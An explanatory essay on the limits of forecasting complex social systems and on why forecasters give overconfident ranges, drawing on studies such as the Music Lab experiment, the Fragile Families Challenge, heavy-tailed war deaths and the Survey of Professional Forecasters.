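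Forecasts of a hard-to-predict outcome need not be overconfident. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier model of how often Twitter users would retweet a post. Averaged over many posts, its predictions closely matched the actual numbers, but it accounted for only about a third of the variation from one post to the next. A forecaster using this model would be overconfident if they treated its best guess for a single post as nearly certain, but not if they gave a suitably wide range for each post.

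People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, and a forecaster who knows why a question is hard has a better chance of judging how wide the forecast range should be.

### Small causes with large effects

In December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after a dispute with local officials. Within two months, protests had brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt. Gardner and Tetlock point out that intelligence analysts had often said these countries were prone to unrest. But the causes of unrest had existed for years and did not indicate when a revolt would come or what would set it off.

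A protester in Cairo had to guess what other people would do. If few turned out, she might be arrested and tortured, and if many did, she would be fairly safe. The sociologist Mark Granovetter devised an example of how much can depend on one person in such a situation. There are 100 people in a square. One will riot without any encouragement, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, up to someone who waits for 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the first person riots alone, even though an opinion survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

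Broad pressures can therefore be easier to foresee than particular events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of John Maynard Keynes in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. His 1919 book on the Treaty of Versailles is famous for anticipating German resentment and another war. But the steps in between, including the rise of the Nazi Party and the British and French policy of appeasement, depended on things nobody could have known in 1919.

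Some subjects are also more regular than others. Tetlock and colleagues draw on a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that long-range forecasting works best where the same few causes operate each time. To build nuclear weapons, a country needs certain technology, money and a willing government, so a forecaster can check for each. Borders change for many local reasons, and both specialists and generalists found these changes harder to forecast. Researchers disagree about how far ahead such regularities help.

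### People copying one another

Hit songs, books and films sell many times more than average ones, yet experts regularly fail to pick them in advance. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether people copying one another's choices could explain both facts. This is hard to study in real markets because nobody can rerun a year to see whether the same song would become a hit again. The researchers therefore built a website, the Music Lab, where they could run the same market several times.

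Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited the site, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. They saw a list of 48 songs by little-known bands, none of which a student-radio DJ or a music editor recognised. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and visitors could not see the counts in other worlds.

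The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's popularity also varied from world to world. To measure this, the researchers took the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds and averaged it over all songs and all pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even without copying, so they split the independent visitors into two random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and the difference between worlds was larger in the second experiment.

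The independent visitors' choices measure how appealing each song was. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, a forecaster could not have predicted in which world a middling song would become a hit, even with more research on the songs or the audience. The forecaster could still have been calibrated by giving a range as wide as the spread of that song's results across the worlds.

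Copying also makes success look more predictable in hindsight than it was. In any one world, visitors seemed to agree about which songs were good, so someone who saw only that world might have thought the winner was obvious.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within them. Women and girls made up 36% of visitors to the first and 74% of visitors to the second, so the greater unpredictability in the second may partly reflect a different audience. The experiment also recorded only about 20 downloads per song in each world. Salganik and colleagues expect copying to be stronger in real markets, where critics and advertising draw attention to a few products. That seems right, though a company that pays for the advertising may find its own product's success easier to predict. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats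 the design with AI language models in place of people and finds that they can herd too.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People's responses to a forecast, such as a recession warning, can make it come true or prove it wrong. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later music market with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the popularity shown for the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this was not true of the market as a whole. A false forecast of popularity could have had a similar effect.

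Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong, and sometimes no published number can be right. Suppose a government imposes restrictions whenever its health ministry publishes a chance of 50% or more for a serious epidemic, and restrictions lower the chance from 60% to 10%. If the ministry publishes a figure of 50% or more, the chance falls to 10%, and if it publishes a lower figure, the chance stays at 60%. The ministry can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, 10% with restrictions and 60% without.

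Warnings are harder to score when people act on them. If a forecaster's warnings lead people to prevent most of the disasters she warns about, she will look overconfident on any measure of calibration, even if every warning was justified when she gave it.

### Structural change

A structural change is a change in how a system works that makes past data a poor guide to its future. Social media companies, for example, often change the algorithms that decide which posts people see. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) fits a model to the growth of posts on X, formerly Twitter, and warns that its estimates hold only for November 2025 to January 2026, because any change to the algorithm may affect how posts spread.

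Gardner and Tetlock give the example of Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics. For several years it made large profits using models of how the prices of similar assets move together. When Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, investors rushed to sell risky assets, and prices that had moved together diverged. The fund lost most of its capital within months.

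A good forecasting record before a structural change may be weak evidence of accuracy after it. Forecasters often cannot predict the change, but they can estimate how often such changes have happened in similar systems and widen their ranges to allow for one.

### Heavy tails

Deaths in wars and losses in market crashes vary much more than adult heights, which never reach ten times the average. Most wars and crashes are fairly small, but a few are so large that they make up much of the total deaths or losses. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

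In a heavy-tailed distribution, the worst case so far is a poor guide to the worst that can happen. In the century after Waterloo, no war between European states killed more than about a million soldiers. The First World War killed about nine million. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, the Dow Jones index of American share prices fell by about 13%, but on 19 October 1987 it fell by 22.6%.

Among large wars between states over the past two centuries, the chance of a war killing more than x people has been roughly proportional to 1/√x. A death toll above 4x is therefore about half as likely as one above x. So when a war breaks the record, it has about an even chance of killing more than four times as many people as the previous worst war, and about a one-in-four chance of killing more than sixteen times as many. Under a bell curve, by contrast, the highest of 100 observations is usually about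 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and a new record has an even chance of beating that by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

The record may also contain no extreme event. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 67% chance of not happening in 40 years. A forecaster who takes the range of possible outcomes from a 40-year record without the disaster will probably leave it out. Her 90% ranges may still contain the outcome about 90% of the time, because the disaster is rare, but she will be badly overconfident about the events that matter most.

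### How predictable are individual lives?

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much of the difficulty would remain with excellent data and methods. One attempt was the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest that included the forecasts of eviction and job training described earlier. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams predicted six outcomes for when the children were 15. Besides eviction and job training, these were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job.

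The teams had 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. They received the age-15 outcomes for half the families to train their models, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. True forecasting would have been harder, because nobody would yet have known any of the age-15 outcomes.

The organisers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. For a yes-or-no outcome, an R² of 0.05 means a Brier score 5% lower than that from always predicting the base rate. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

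These results were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four pieces of information: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The simple model beat many of the teams. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so someone who saw how well 160 teams agreed might have trusted their predictions far too much.

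Some of the events the teams missed happened after the data ended. In Nautilus' *Can the path of a child's life*, Ian Lundberg, one of the organisers, gave the example of a parent dying during the child's adolescence. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) also cites the long gap between the data and the outcomes as a reason for the errors, since many such shocks can occur in that time.

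The 2017 Challenge covered only six outcomes, and the organisers might have happened to choose unpredictable ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested this by predicting 484 outcomes for the same group of families, with up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single piece of information was only 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than predicting the average for everyone.

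A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (an R² of 0.62) and the household's income (0.53). Scales that combined several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, probably because random variation in the answers partly cancels out. National averages may be easier to forecast than individual lives for the same reason, although a shock that affects everyone at once does not cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods, and newer methods might predict better.

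*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 competition that applied some of the newer methods to a different question. In it, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some worked with a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were known, and others with government records on almost six million people.

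Sivak and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best model scored 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the government records. Of the people the records model predicted would have a child, only 55% did. A large language model and a transformer, the type of neural network behind such models, each scored 0.57 on the records, no better than an older method based on decision trees. On the survey, a model that used only people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64. Adding more people to the data would probably not have helped much, since the gains became very small after about 100,000 people.

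Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on prediction scores. They simulated people whose chances of having a child depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, whether they wanted a child, and luck in how quickly a woman conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and the assumed rate of contraceptive failure. This ceiling is probably too high, because the simulation leaves out luck in finding a partner or keeping a job. Biological chance explains only part of the difficulty, since 0.76 is below the ceiling.

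Neither R² nor F1 directly measures overconfidence. F1 scores only yes-or-no predictions, so a 51% forecast gets the same credit as a 99% forecast.

### Which posts spread

Social media provide far more data than surveys of families. Martin and colleagues studied 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that contained links, and tried to predict, before anyone had retweeted a post, how many retweets it would get. Their best models reached an R² of 0.42 on all the posts, and 0.48 on a smaller set with fuller data. Models that used only information about the content reached less than 0.05. The number of retweets the user had received in the past was almost as useful as all the information combined.

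Other researchers report better results, but many of them first observe how a post does in its early hours, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". Peeking works because popular posts tend to become more popular, but it doesn't help someone decide what to write.

In a simulation of how posts spread through a network with seven million users, the highest possible R² was about 0.93 when all posts were equally infectious and the forecaster knew everything except how chance would play out. When infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how infectious each post was. It fell because unusually infectious posts sometimes spread very far and sometimes did not, and these rare successes made up much of the variation. Small errors in judging infectiousness lowered the ceiling further. The simulated network was much simpler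 than Twitter, so these figures are only a rough guide to the real limits.

Online popularity remains hard to predict in more recent studies. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) found that language models did poorly when asked directly how popular a hashtag would be, although their reasoning improved the predictions of a statistical model. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now far behind the best, so the first result may be out of date. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) compared Reddit posts with the topics that were popular on Wikipedia at the time. The successful posts that were hardest for its model to recognise had spread because they drew on a community's own humour, were relatable, or caused outrage.

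### Can anyone know the ceiling?

The ceiling in each of these studies applies to the data and methods it used. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) separate aleatoric error, which comes from true randomness, from epistemic error, which better measurements, more information or better models could remove. They argue that researchers cannot tell how much of the remaining error is aleatoric, because they cannot know when they have removed all the epistemic error. A low score therefore shows that an outcome is hard to predict now, but not that it always will be.

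Their argument seems right, but it doesn't justify narrow forecast ranges. A forecaster has to choose a range using the information available today, and the possibility that a better method will one day predict an outcome is no reason to be surer of that outcome now.

### A range that is too narrow because of a modelling mistake

A forecaster whose judgement is unbiased can still give ranges that are too narrow by leaving one source of uncertainty out of a model. Suppose an index of a country's output changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each year's noise has a permanent effect, so a bad year lowers the index in every later year. The forecaster estimates the drift from the average change over the past 40 years.

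Each year's noise has a variance of 2² = 4. The noise is independent from year to year, so the variances add, and after 25 years the total has a variance of 25 × 4 = 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the forecaster treats the estimated drift as exact, the 90% range extends 1.645 × 10 ≈ 16.4 points on either side of the forecast.

But the estimated drift comes from 40 noisy years, so it has a variance of its own, 4/40 = 0.1. An error in the drift repeats every year. If the estimate is 0.3 points too high, the forecast is 0.3 points too high after one year and 7.5 points too high after 25. The error after h years is h times the error in the drift, so its variance is h² times as large. In total,

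variance of the forecast error = 4h + 0.1h²

At 25 years the variance is 100 + 62.5 = 162.5, which gives a standard deviation of 12.7. The correct 90% range extends 21 points on either side. The forecaster's range extends only 16.4 points on either side and contains the outcome about 80% of the time, so the outcome falls outside it about twice as often as claimed.

| Years ahead | Variance from noise | Variance from uncertain drift | Coverage of the "90%" range |
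|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 25 | 100 | 62.5 | 80% |
| 40 | 160 | 160 | 76% |
| 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 62% |

The noise variance grows in proportion to the forecast horizon h, and the neglected part of the variance grows with h². The neglected part is h/40 times the noise variance, so the two are equal at h = 40, when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

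The mistake barely affects short-range forecasts, so a forecaster could make it for years and still appear well calibrated. Similarly, economists' forecast ranges for growth were clearly too narrow only at longer horizons, though this mistake is just one possible reason.

An unforeseen structural break would make coverage worse. Suppose after ten years the drift rises or falls permanently by 1 point a year. By year 25 the index would be 15 points away from where it would have been without the break. The forecaster's range would then contain the outcome only 54% of the time, and even the range that was correct before the break would contain it only 68% of the time. The break would also be hard to notice, because 1 point is only half the standard deviation of a year's noise. Ten years after the break, chance alone would still produce an apparent shift that large about one time in six.

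A forecaster can allow for a break without knowing when it will come. If a break like this one had a one-in-three chance, the 90% range at 25 years would need to extend about 25 points on either side, roughly one and a half times as far as the original range.

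## Why forecasters are surer than they should be

The forecaster who treated an estimated trend as exact gave ranges that were too narrow because she left out some of her uncertainty. Most forecasters don't use a written model, but many seem to make the same mistake. Researchers have suggested that forecasters may think of too few ways to be wrong, trust their own information too much, learn too little from mistakes, or benefit from sounding certain. Other researchers argue that random error and badly chosen questions produce much of the measured overconfidence.

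### Thinking of too few ways to be wrong

An economist who expects growth of 2% can easily imagine 1.5% or 2.5%, because both fit the story she has in mind. A pandemic or a banking collapse needs a different story, and if she doesn't think of one, she gives those outcomes almost no probability. People don't seem to search very widely. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) cites an experiment that asked people for every reason they could think of for and against each answer to a question. They produced about three on average, and four at most.

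*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) found that people often recognise their ignorance but handle it wrongly. Early researchers Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa had begged the people in their study to "Admit what you don't know!" The 2023 finding complicates the idea behind that plea, that people who remember how little they know should give wider ranges.

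In their first experiment, 594 people answered online questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. They set a bar for each range of minutes, making it longer for more likely ranges, and earned a bonus under a rule that rewarded honest answers. Other questions covered incomes, house prices, education and temperatures, and a computer picked the city at random each time. A good answer should be more spread out than the commutes themselves, because commutes vary from worker to worker and the person answering doesn't know exactly how they vary.

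Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated each answer was, from 0 (the same probability for every range) to 1 (all the probability in one range). The real distributions averaged 0.40 and people's answers averaged 0.44, so people had a fairly good idea of how much commutes and incomes vary. But they often put the peak in the wrong place, and to be calibrated despite those mistakes, they needed to spread their probabilities more widely, to a concentration of only 0.24. On average, they overstated the chance of the ranges they favoured by 10 percentage points.

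The researchers told about half of the participants the median for each city. This made their answers more accurate but no more concentrated, so people with less information were just as sure as people with more. In a second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers tried to make the difference obvious by giving some participants the most common range for three questions and withholding it for the next three. Those participants' answers did not become more spread out without it.

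The third experiment shows that people overlook the chance that their best guess is wrong. It used 960 people who had passed a short maths quiz. One group picked which of five ranges they thought was most common and gave the chance that a random person fell in it. The other group estimated the share of people in the most common range, whichever range that was. The first group's answers should have been lower, because they might have picked the wrong range, yet the two groups gave almost the same answers, 41% and 42%. The true share was 41%, but the ranges that the first group picked held only 28% of people.

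Some participants also rated how confident they were about which range was the most common. Those who were not at all confident gave probabilities about 14 points below the other group's estimates of the share, and they were right to go lower. But those who were extremely confident gave probabilities about 15 points above those estimates, when even someone certain of the range should only match the share. Soll and colleagues think people average their two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them.

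Suppose a woman believes that 60% of workers fall in the most common of five ranges and 10% in each of the others, but is only 50% sure which range is the most common. The chance that a random worker is in the range she picks is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. If she averaged 60% and 50%, she would say 55%. If she were 95% sure of the range, the right answer would be 57.5%, but averaging would give 77.5%. A forecaster who is very confident in a theory could make the same mistake by giving an event a higher probability than the theory implies.

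These experiments do not show that the same thing happens in professional forecasting. The participants were members of the public, their bonuses averaged less than a dollar, and they were judging facts about cities, not future events. Soll and colleagues say they do not know whether experts in risk make the same error. The experiments also leave narrow search largely untested, because participants chose among ranges already on the screen. Real forecasters have to come up with the ranges themselves, so they may make both errors at once.

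### Trusting private information too much

Private information is whatever a forecaster has that others lack, such as her own model, a conversation with a client or a personal reading of the news. It contains some truth and some noise. A forecaster who underestimates the noise will change her forecast too much in response to it and give too narrow a range of likely outcomes.

Suppose she expects inflation of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and then a private estimate points to 4%. If the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points, Bayes' rule gives the weight it deserves:

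weight = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

Her forecast should therefore rise by a fifth of the two-point gap, to 2.4%. If she believes the noise is only 1 point, the weight becomes 1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5 and her forecast rises to 3%.

| | Judges the noise correctly | Thinks the noise is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the private estimate | 20% | 50% |
| New forecast | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Width of the "90%" range | ±1.5 points | ±1.2 points |
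| Share of outcomes inside it | 90% | 70% |

The overconfident forecaster raised her forecast by one point, and on average the new forecast will be 0.6 points too high. Economists can therefore look for overconfidence even when forecasters state no ranges, by comparing each change in a forecast with the error that follows. If forecasters use their information well, the changes and the errors should be unrelated.

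The average of many forecasts can move too little even when each forecaster is overconfident. If inflation is heading for 4% and every forecaster receives a separate private estimate, the noise cancels out and the average estimate is 4%. But each forecaster gives her own estimate a weight of only 0.5, so the average forecast rises only from 2% to 3%. Calibrated forecasters would give their private estimates even less weight, and their average would also move too little, so a slow-moving average is not evidence against overconfidence.

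Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found both patterns in the Survey of Professional Forecasters' inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020. For each point an individual economist raised a year-ahead forecast, inflation came in about 0.2 points lower relative to that forecast. For each point the average forecast rose, inflation came in about 1.1 points higher relative to it. The economists' stated ranges were also too narrow, with their 95% ranges containing the outcome about 85% of the time and their 66% ranges about 59%.

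The economists gave too much weight to past inflation and to the previous quarter's average forecast, which the survey publishes, but too little to changes in the unemployment rate and the exchange rate. To explain this, Broer and Kohlhas propose that forecasters also underrate other people's information. Someone who does that will misread any figure that reflects other people's choices, sometimes giving it too much weight and sometimes too little. Broer and Kohlhas cite a survey of company managers in New Zealand, whose answers implied that they thought their own inflation expectations were about 45% more accurate than other managers'. But forecasters in IARPA's tournament ranked their own expertise too low, so this part of the explanation may not apply to everyone.

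Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, looked more directly at what the economists knew. The survey form shows the latest official figures next to the boxes where economists enter their forecasts, so they almost certainly see them. Each economist had forecast those figures a quarter earlier, and the gap between that forecast and the official figure measures how much the public news surprised them. Adam and colleagues used these gaps to split each change in a forecast into a response to public news, a part that depended on the earlier forecast, and a remainder.

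They did this for 14 variables, including growth, unemployment and interest rates. Economists overreacted to the remainder for most variables and horizons, usually underreacted to public news, and always stayed too close to their earlier forecasts. In the model that fits these patterns, forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. The forecaster in the table underestimates it by a factor of two, the low end of this range.

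Adam and colleagues also tested whether the remainder was private information. They divided it into the part that all the economists shared in a given quarter and the part specific to each economist. If the remainder comes from noisy private estimates, the shared part should be mostly truth and the individual part mostly noise. Replacing an economist's whole remainder with the shared part made the forecasts substantially more accurate, and replacing it with the individual part made them worse.

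Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Broer and Kohlhas's result for individuals is statistically clear, but changes in forecasts explain only about 2% of the variation in errors. Individual economists revised their forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates too little rather than too much. In both studies, the researchers also judged economists by patterns found later, in decades of data that the economists did not yet have. Neither study explains why people trust their private information too much. Adam and colleagues say the reason could be sincere overconfidence or a wish to stand out from other forecasters.

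### Learning too little from mistakes

Whatever makes people overconfident at first, they can stay that way even as outcomes keep falling outside their ranges. Experience corrects them only if they find out that they were wrong, admit it, and lower their confidence the next time, and each of these steps can fail.

The results of a long-range forecast may come too late for the forecaster to learn much from them. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts will see the results of only three or four rounds in a career. The results can also be unclear, because a forecast made in words, with no deadline, is seldom proved clearly wrong. Tetlock saw this in the 1980s, according to the Long Now Foundation. Liberal experts had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool, and conservative experts had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both sides explained away what happened after Mikhail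 Gorbachev came to power. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

He heard similar defences from experts on the Iraq War. Some said that things had almost gone their way and that they would be proved right later. The second claim is sometimes true. An economist who warned in 2004 of an American housing crash was right but early. But if she had said it was 90% likely within a year, she was overconfident about the timing, and a forecast with a date would have shown that.

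Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember an outcome as more predictable than it was. It can stop people from learning even when the result is clear and they make no excuses. Someone who wrongly remembers half-expecting a recession will not be very surprised by it and will see little reason to doubt their next forecast.

Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, tested whether surprise corrects confidence. In their first study, 446 people guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs and said how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. On average they said 66%, but they were right 36% of the time. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. After learning the true weight, they rated their surprise from 0 to 100, averaging 61 when they had been wrong and 29 when they had been right. The more confident they had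 been, the more surprised they were to be wrong, which is a sensible reaction.

Results conflict on whether surprise makes people more careful afterwards. In a second study, 115 people made twenty guesses about weights and numbered bingo balls. They became less confident after a wrong answer, but how surprised they felt made no further difference. In a third study, 151 people guessed weights and the number of heads in ten coin flips, and the more surprised they were, the less confident they were in the next round. Over twenty rounds, their average confidence fell from 60% to 53%. They were right 50% of the time overall, so quick, clear feedback brought them closer to calibration. But they were about equally confident on both tasks, although they were right 61% of the time about the coins and only 40% about the weights.

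People who learned the answer within seconds therefore improved a little, and most political forecasters find out much less, and much later. Weather forecasters, who soon see whether it rained, are well calibrated, which fits this explanation. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters fit it less well, since the more experienced ones were no less overconfident despite years of regular results. Weak learning also explains only why overconfidence lasts, not why people start out overconfident rather than underconfident.

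### Rewards for sounding certain

A forecaster may know that a range should be wider and still publish a narrow one, because audiences want useful answers. Soll and colleagues give the example of someone who is 90% confident that a journey will take between 3 hours and 5 days. The statement may be perfectly calibrated, but the range is too wide to help anyone plan the trip.

Economists have also worked out how competition could make forecasts bolder. Suppose only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. A forecast close to the average will probably do quite well, but many rivals will have given nearly the same number. If a forecaster moves a little from the average toward her private information, she hardly lowers her chance of being closest, and she would share the prize with fewer rivals if she won. Reputation can have a similar effect. Well-informed forecasters have good reason to change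 their forecasts sharply, so poorly informed ones may do the same to look well informed. But a forecaster who fears being wrong alone may stay close to the crowd and change her forecasts too little.

Some evidence suggests that much of the overconfidence is sincere. The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names, so an economist gains little fame from a bold one. Broer and Kohlhas compared forecasters at financial firms, who often have clients to impress, with forecasters at other companies, and found that the two groups overreacted by almost exactly the same amount. This evidence is not conclusive, because some economists may send the survey the forecast they have already given their clients.

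Their other test, of whether forecast errors are related to public information, is more informative. A forecaster who exaggerates private information to win a contest still has reason to use public information efficiently, so in models of this kind, errors are unrelated to public figures such as the unemployment rate. In the survey, however, the errors are related to such figures. Broer and Kohlhas conclude that the best-known models of strategic forecasting cannot explain the data by themselves, but accept that some combination of models might.

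Experiments also suggest that overconfidence is more than bluffing. The people guessing weights and commuting times were overconfident even though they had no audience or career at stake, and Soll and colleagues paid theirs for honest answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1982 review by Baruch Fischhoff that found rewards, warnings and clearer instructions relatively ineffective at removing overconfidence. If people had been bluffing, rewards for accuracy should have reduced their overconfidence.

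Incentives probably matter more for television pundits and consultants than for anonymous survey respondents, but these studies did not test their effect. Incentives can also make public forecasts overconfident when no one exaggerates their certainty. If employers and producers prefer people who sound certain, they will tend to hire people who really are certain, so the public will hear from a more overconfident group than the profession as a whole.

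### Could random error explain it?

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error can make judgments look overconfident or underconfident depending on the direction of the analysis.

Suppose a forecaster's private probabilities are always correct. She thinks 200 events each have a 70% chance of happening and another 200 each have a 90% chance. But she is careless, and a quarter of the time she reports the other number.

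| Private probability | Reported as 70% | Reported as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 events, 105 happen | 50 events, 35 happen |
| 90% | 50 events, 45 happen | 150 events, 135 happen |
| Total | 200 events, 150 happen (75%) | 200 events, 170 happen (85%) |

In a hypothetical forecaster's record, events she reported at 90% happened 85% of the time, which looks like overconfidence, while events she reported at 70% happened 75% of the time, which looks like underconfidence. But if the events are sorted by their true probability, those with a true chance of 90% received an average report of 85%, so she looks too cautious about likely events. Her reports averaged 80% and 80% of the events happened, so overall she was neither overconfident nor underconfident.

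A forecaster's judgment may also vary with her mood or with the last article she read, which would have the same effect as a slip in recording her forecast. Harvey (1997) replied that researchers who make this argument seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Whatever the reason for the gap, people who rely on this forecaster should treat her 90% as 85%, and she should make the same correction herself if she knows that her judgment varies.

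Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, applied a similar argument to the finding that people are most overconfident on hard questions. When a question has two possible answers, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so random error can only raise a true confidence of 50% and can only lower one of 100%. This makes people look overconfident on very hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones.

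Luck adds to the pattern. Suppose two people both know enough to get 75% of questions right, and both say they are 75% confident. If one happens to get 70% and the other 80%, the first will look overconfident and the second underconfident, and the first will seem to have had a harder test. When Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their own data for these two effects, the rise in overconfidence for every 10-point fall in accuracy shrank from about 6 points to about 2, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

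### Were the questions fair?

Gigerenzer and colleagues raised a different objection, arguing that people judge such questions by clues that usually work, such as whether a German city has a football team in the top league. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a team, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this clue and says "91%" will be calibrated over all such pairs. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. Most people wrongly choose New York. On a test full of such questions, a sensible person will look overconfident.

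In one study, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The cities were a random sample of the large cities in West Germany. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 67% confident on average and right 53% of the time. On the city questions, they were right about 72% of the time, and their average confidence was close to that.

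The students also estimated how many questions they had got right in each set of 50. Their estimates were too low by about one answer on the general-knowledge questions and by about nine on the city questions. They were overconfident about individual general-knowledge answers but fairly accurate about their total on those questions. This suggests that a forecaster might judge her own reliability better by asking how many of her last 50 forecasts came true than by asking how sure she is of the next one.

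Critics replied that the city questions were simply easier. Juslin and colleagues tested this by collecting results from 130 groups of people who had answered two-choice general-knowledge questions. For 95 of the groups, researchers had selected the questions or had not clearly described how they chose them. For the other 35, they had drawn the questions at random from a defined set. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones. When both kinds were equally hard, with about 65% correct, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore explains a good part of the effect, but some overconfidence remained on hard questions drawn at random.

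### Which findings survive

Random error that raises reported confidence as often as it lowers it leaves the average unchanged, as in the table. Such error therefore can't easily explain a large gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. Juslin and colleagues estimate that the limits of the scale can create a gap of about 6 points on very hard two-choice questions. The gap was 30 points for the people guessing weights and for the economists in Campbell and Moore's study. Error may have inflated the economists' confidence somewhat, because the study used the highest of several numbers each economist gave, and the highest is often one that error has pushed up. But only very large errors could produce a 30-point gap.

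Random errors in the width of ranges also don't explain low coverage. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges are a quarter too wide half the time and a quarter too narrow the other half. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, her ranges will still contain them about 78% of the time. The finance chiefs' 80% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time. However, coverage depends on the confidence level the researcher asks for. In Moore and Schatz's second study, people's 50% ranges contained the answer about two-thirds of the time. Moore and Schatz cite earlier evidence that people make 50% and 98% ranges about equally wide, which would make the first too wide and the second much too narrow.

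The objection about unfair questions applies to some studies more than others. Soll and colleagues chose their cities at random and still found overconfidence of 10 points. The Survey of Professional Forecasters covers growth and inflation every quarter, whether or not anything surprising is coming. Tetlock's questions and the COVID-19 forecasts are more open to the objection. Researchers asked about the pandemic because it was extraordinary, and a rule of thumb that works in most years may fail badly in a year like that.

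Findings that depend on sorting forecasts by confidence are much less secure. Random error alone could produce the IARPA forecasters' slight overconfidence, which came mostly from their most confident forecasts. It probably cannot explain Tetlock's finding that about 15% of "impossible" events happened. If a quarter of the 0% forecasts were mistakes and the rest were correct, the events behind the mistakes would need an average chance of 60%, and few experts would write 0 when they meant 60%. The tendency to be more overconfident on harder questions remains after allowing for random error, but it is weaker.

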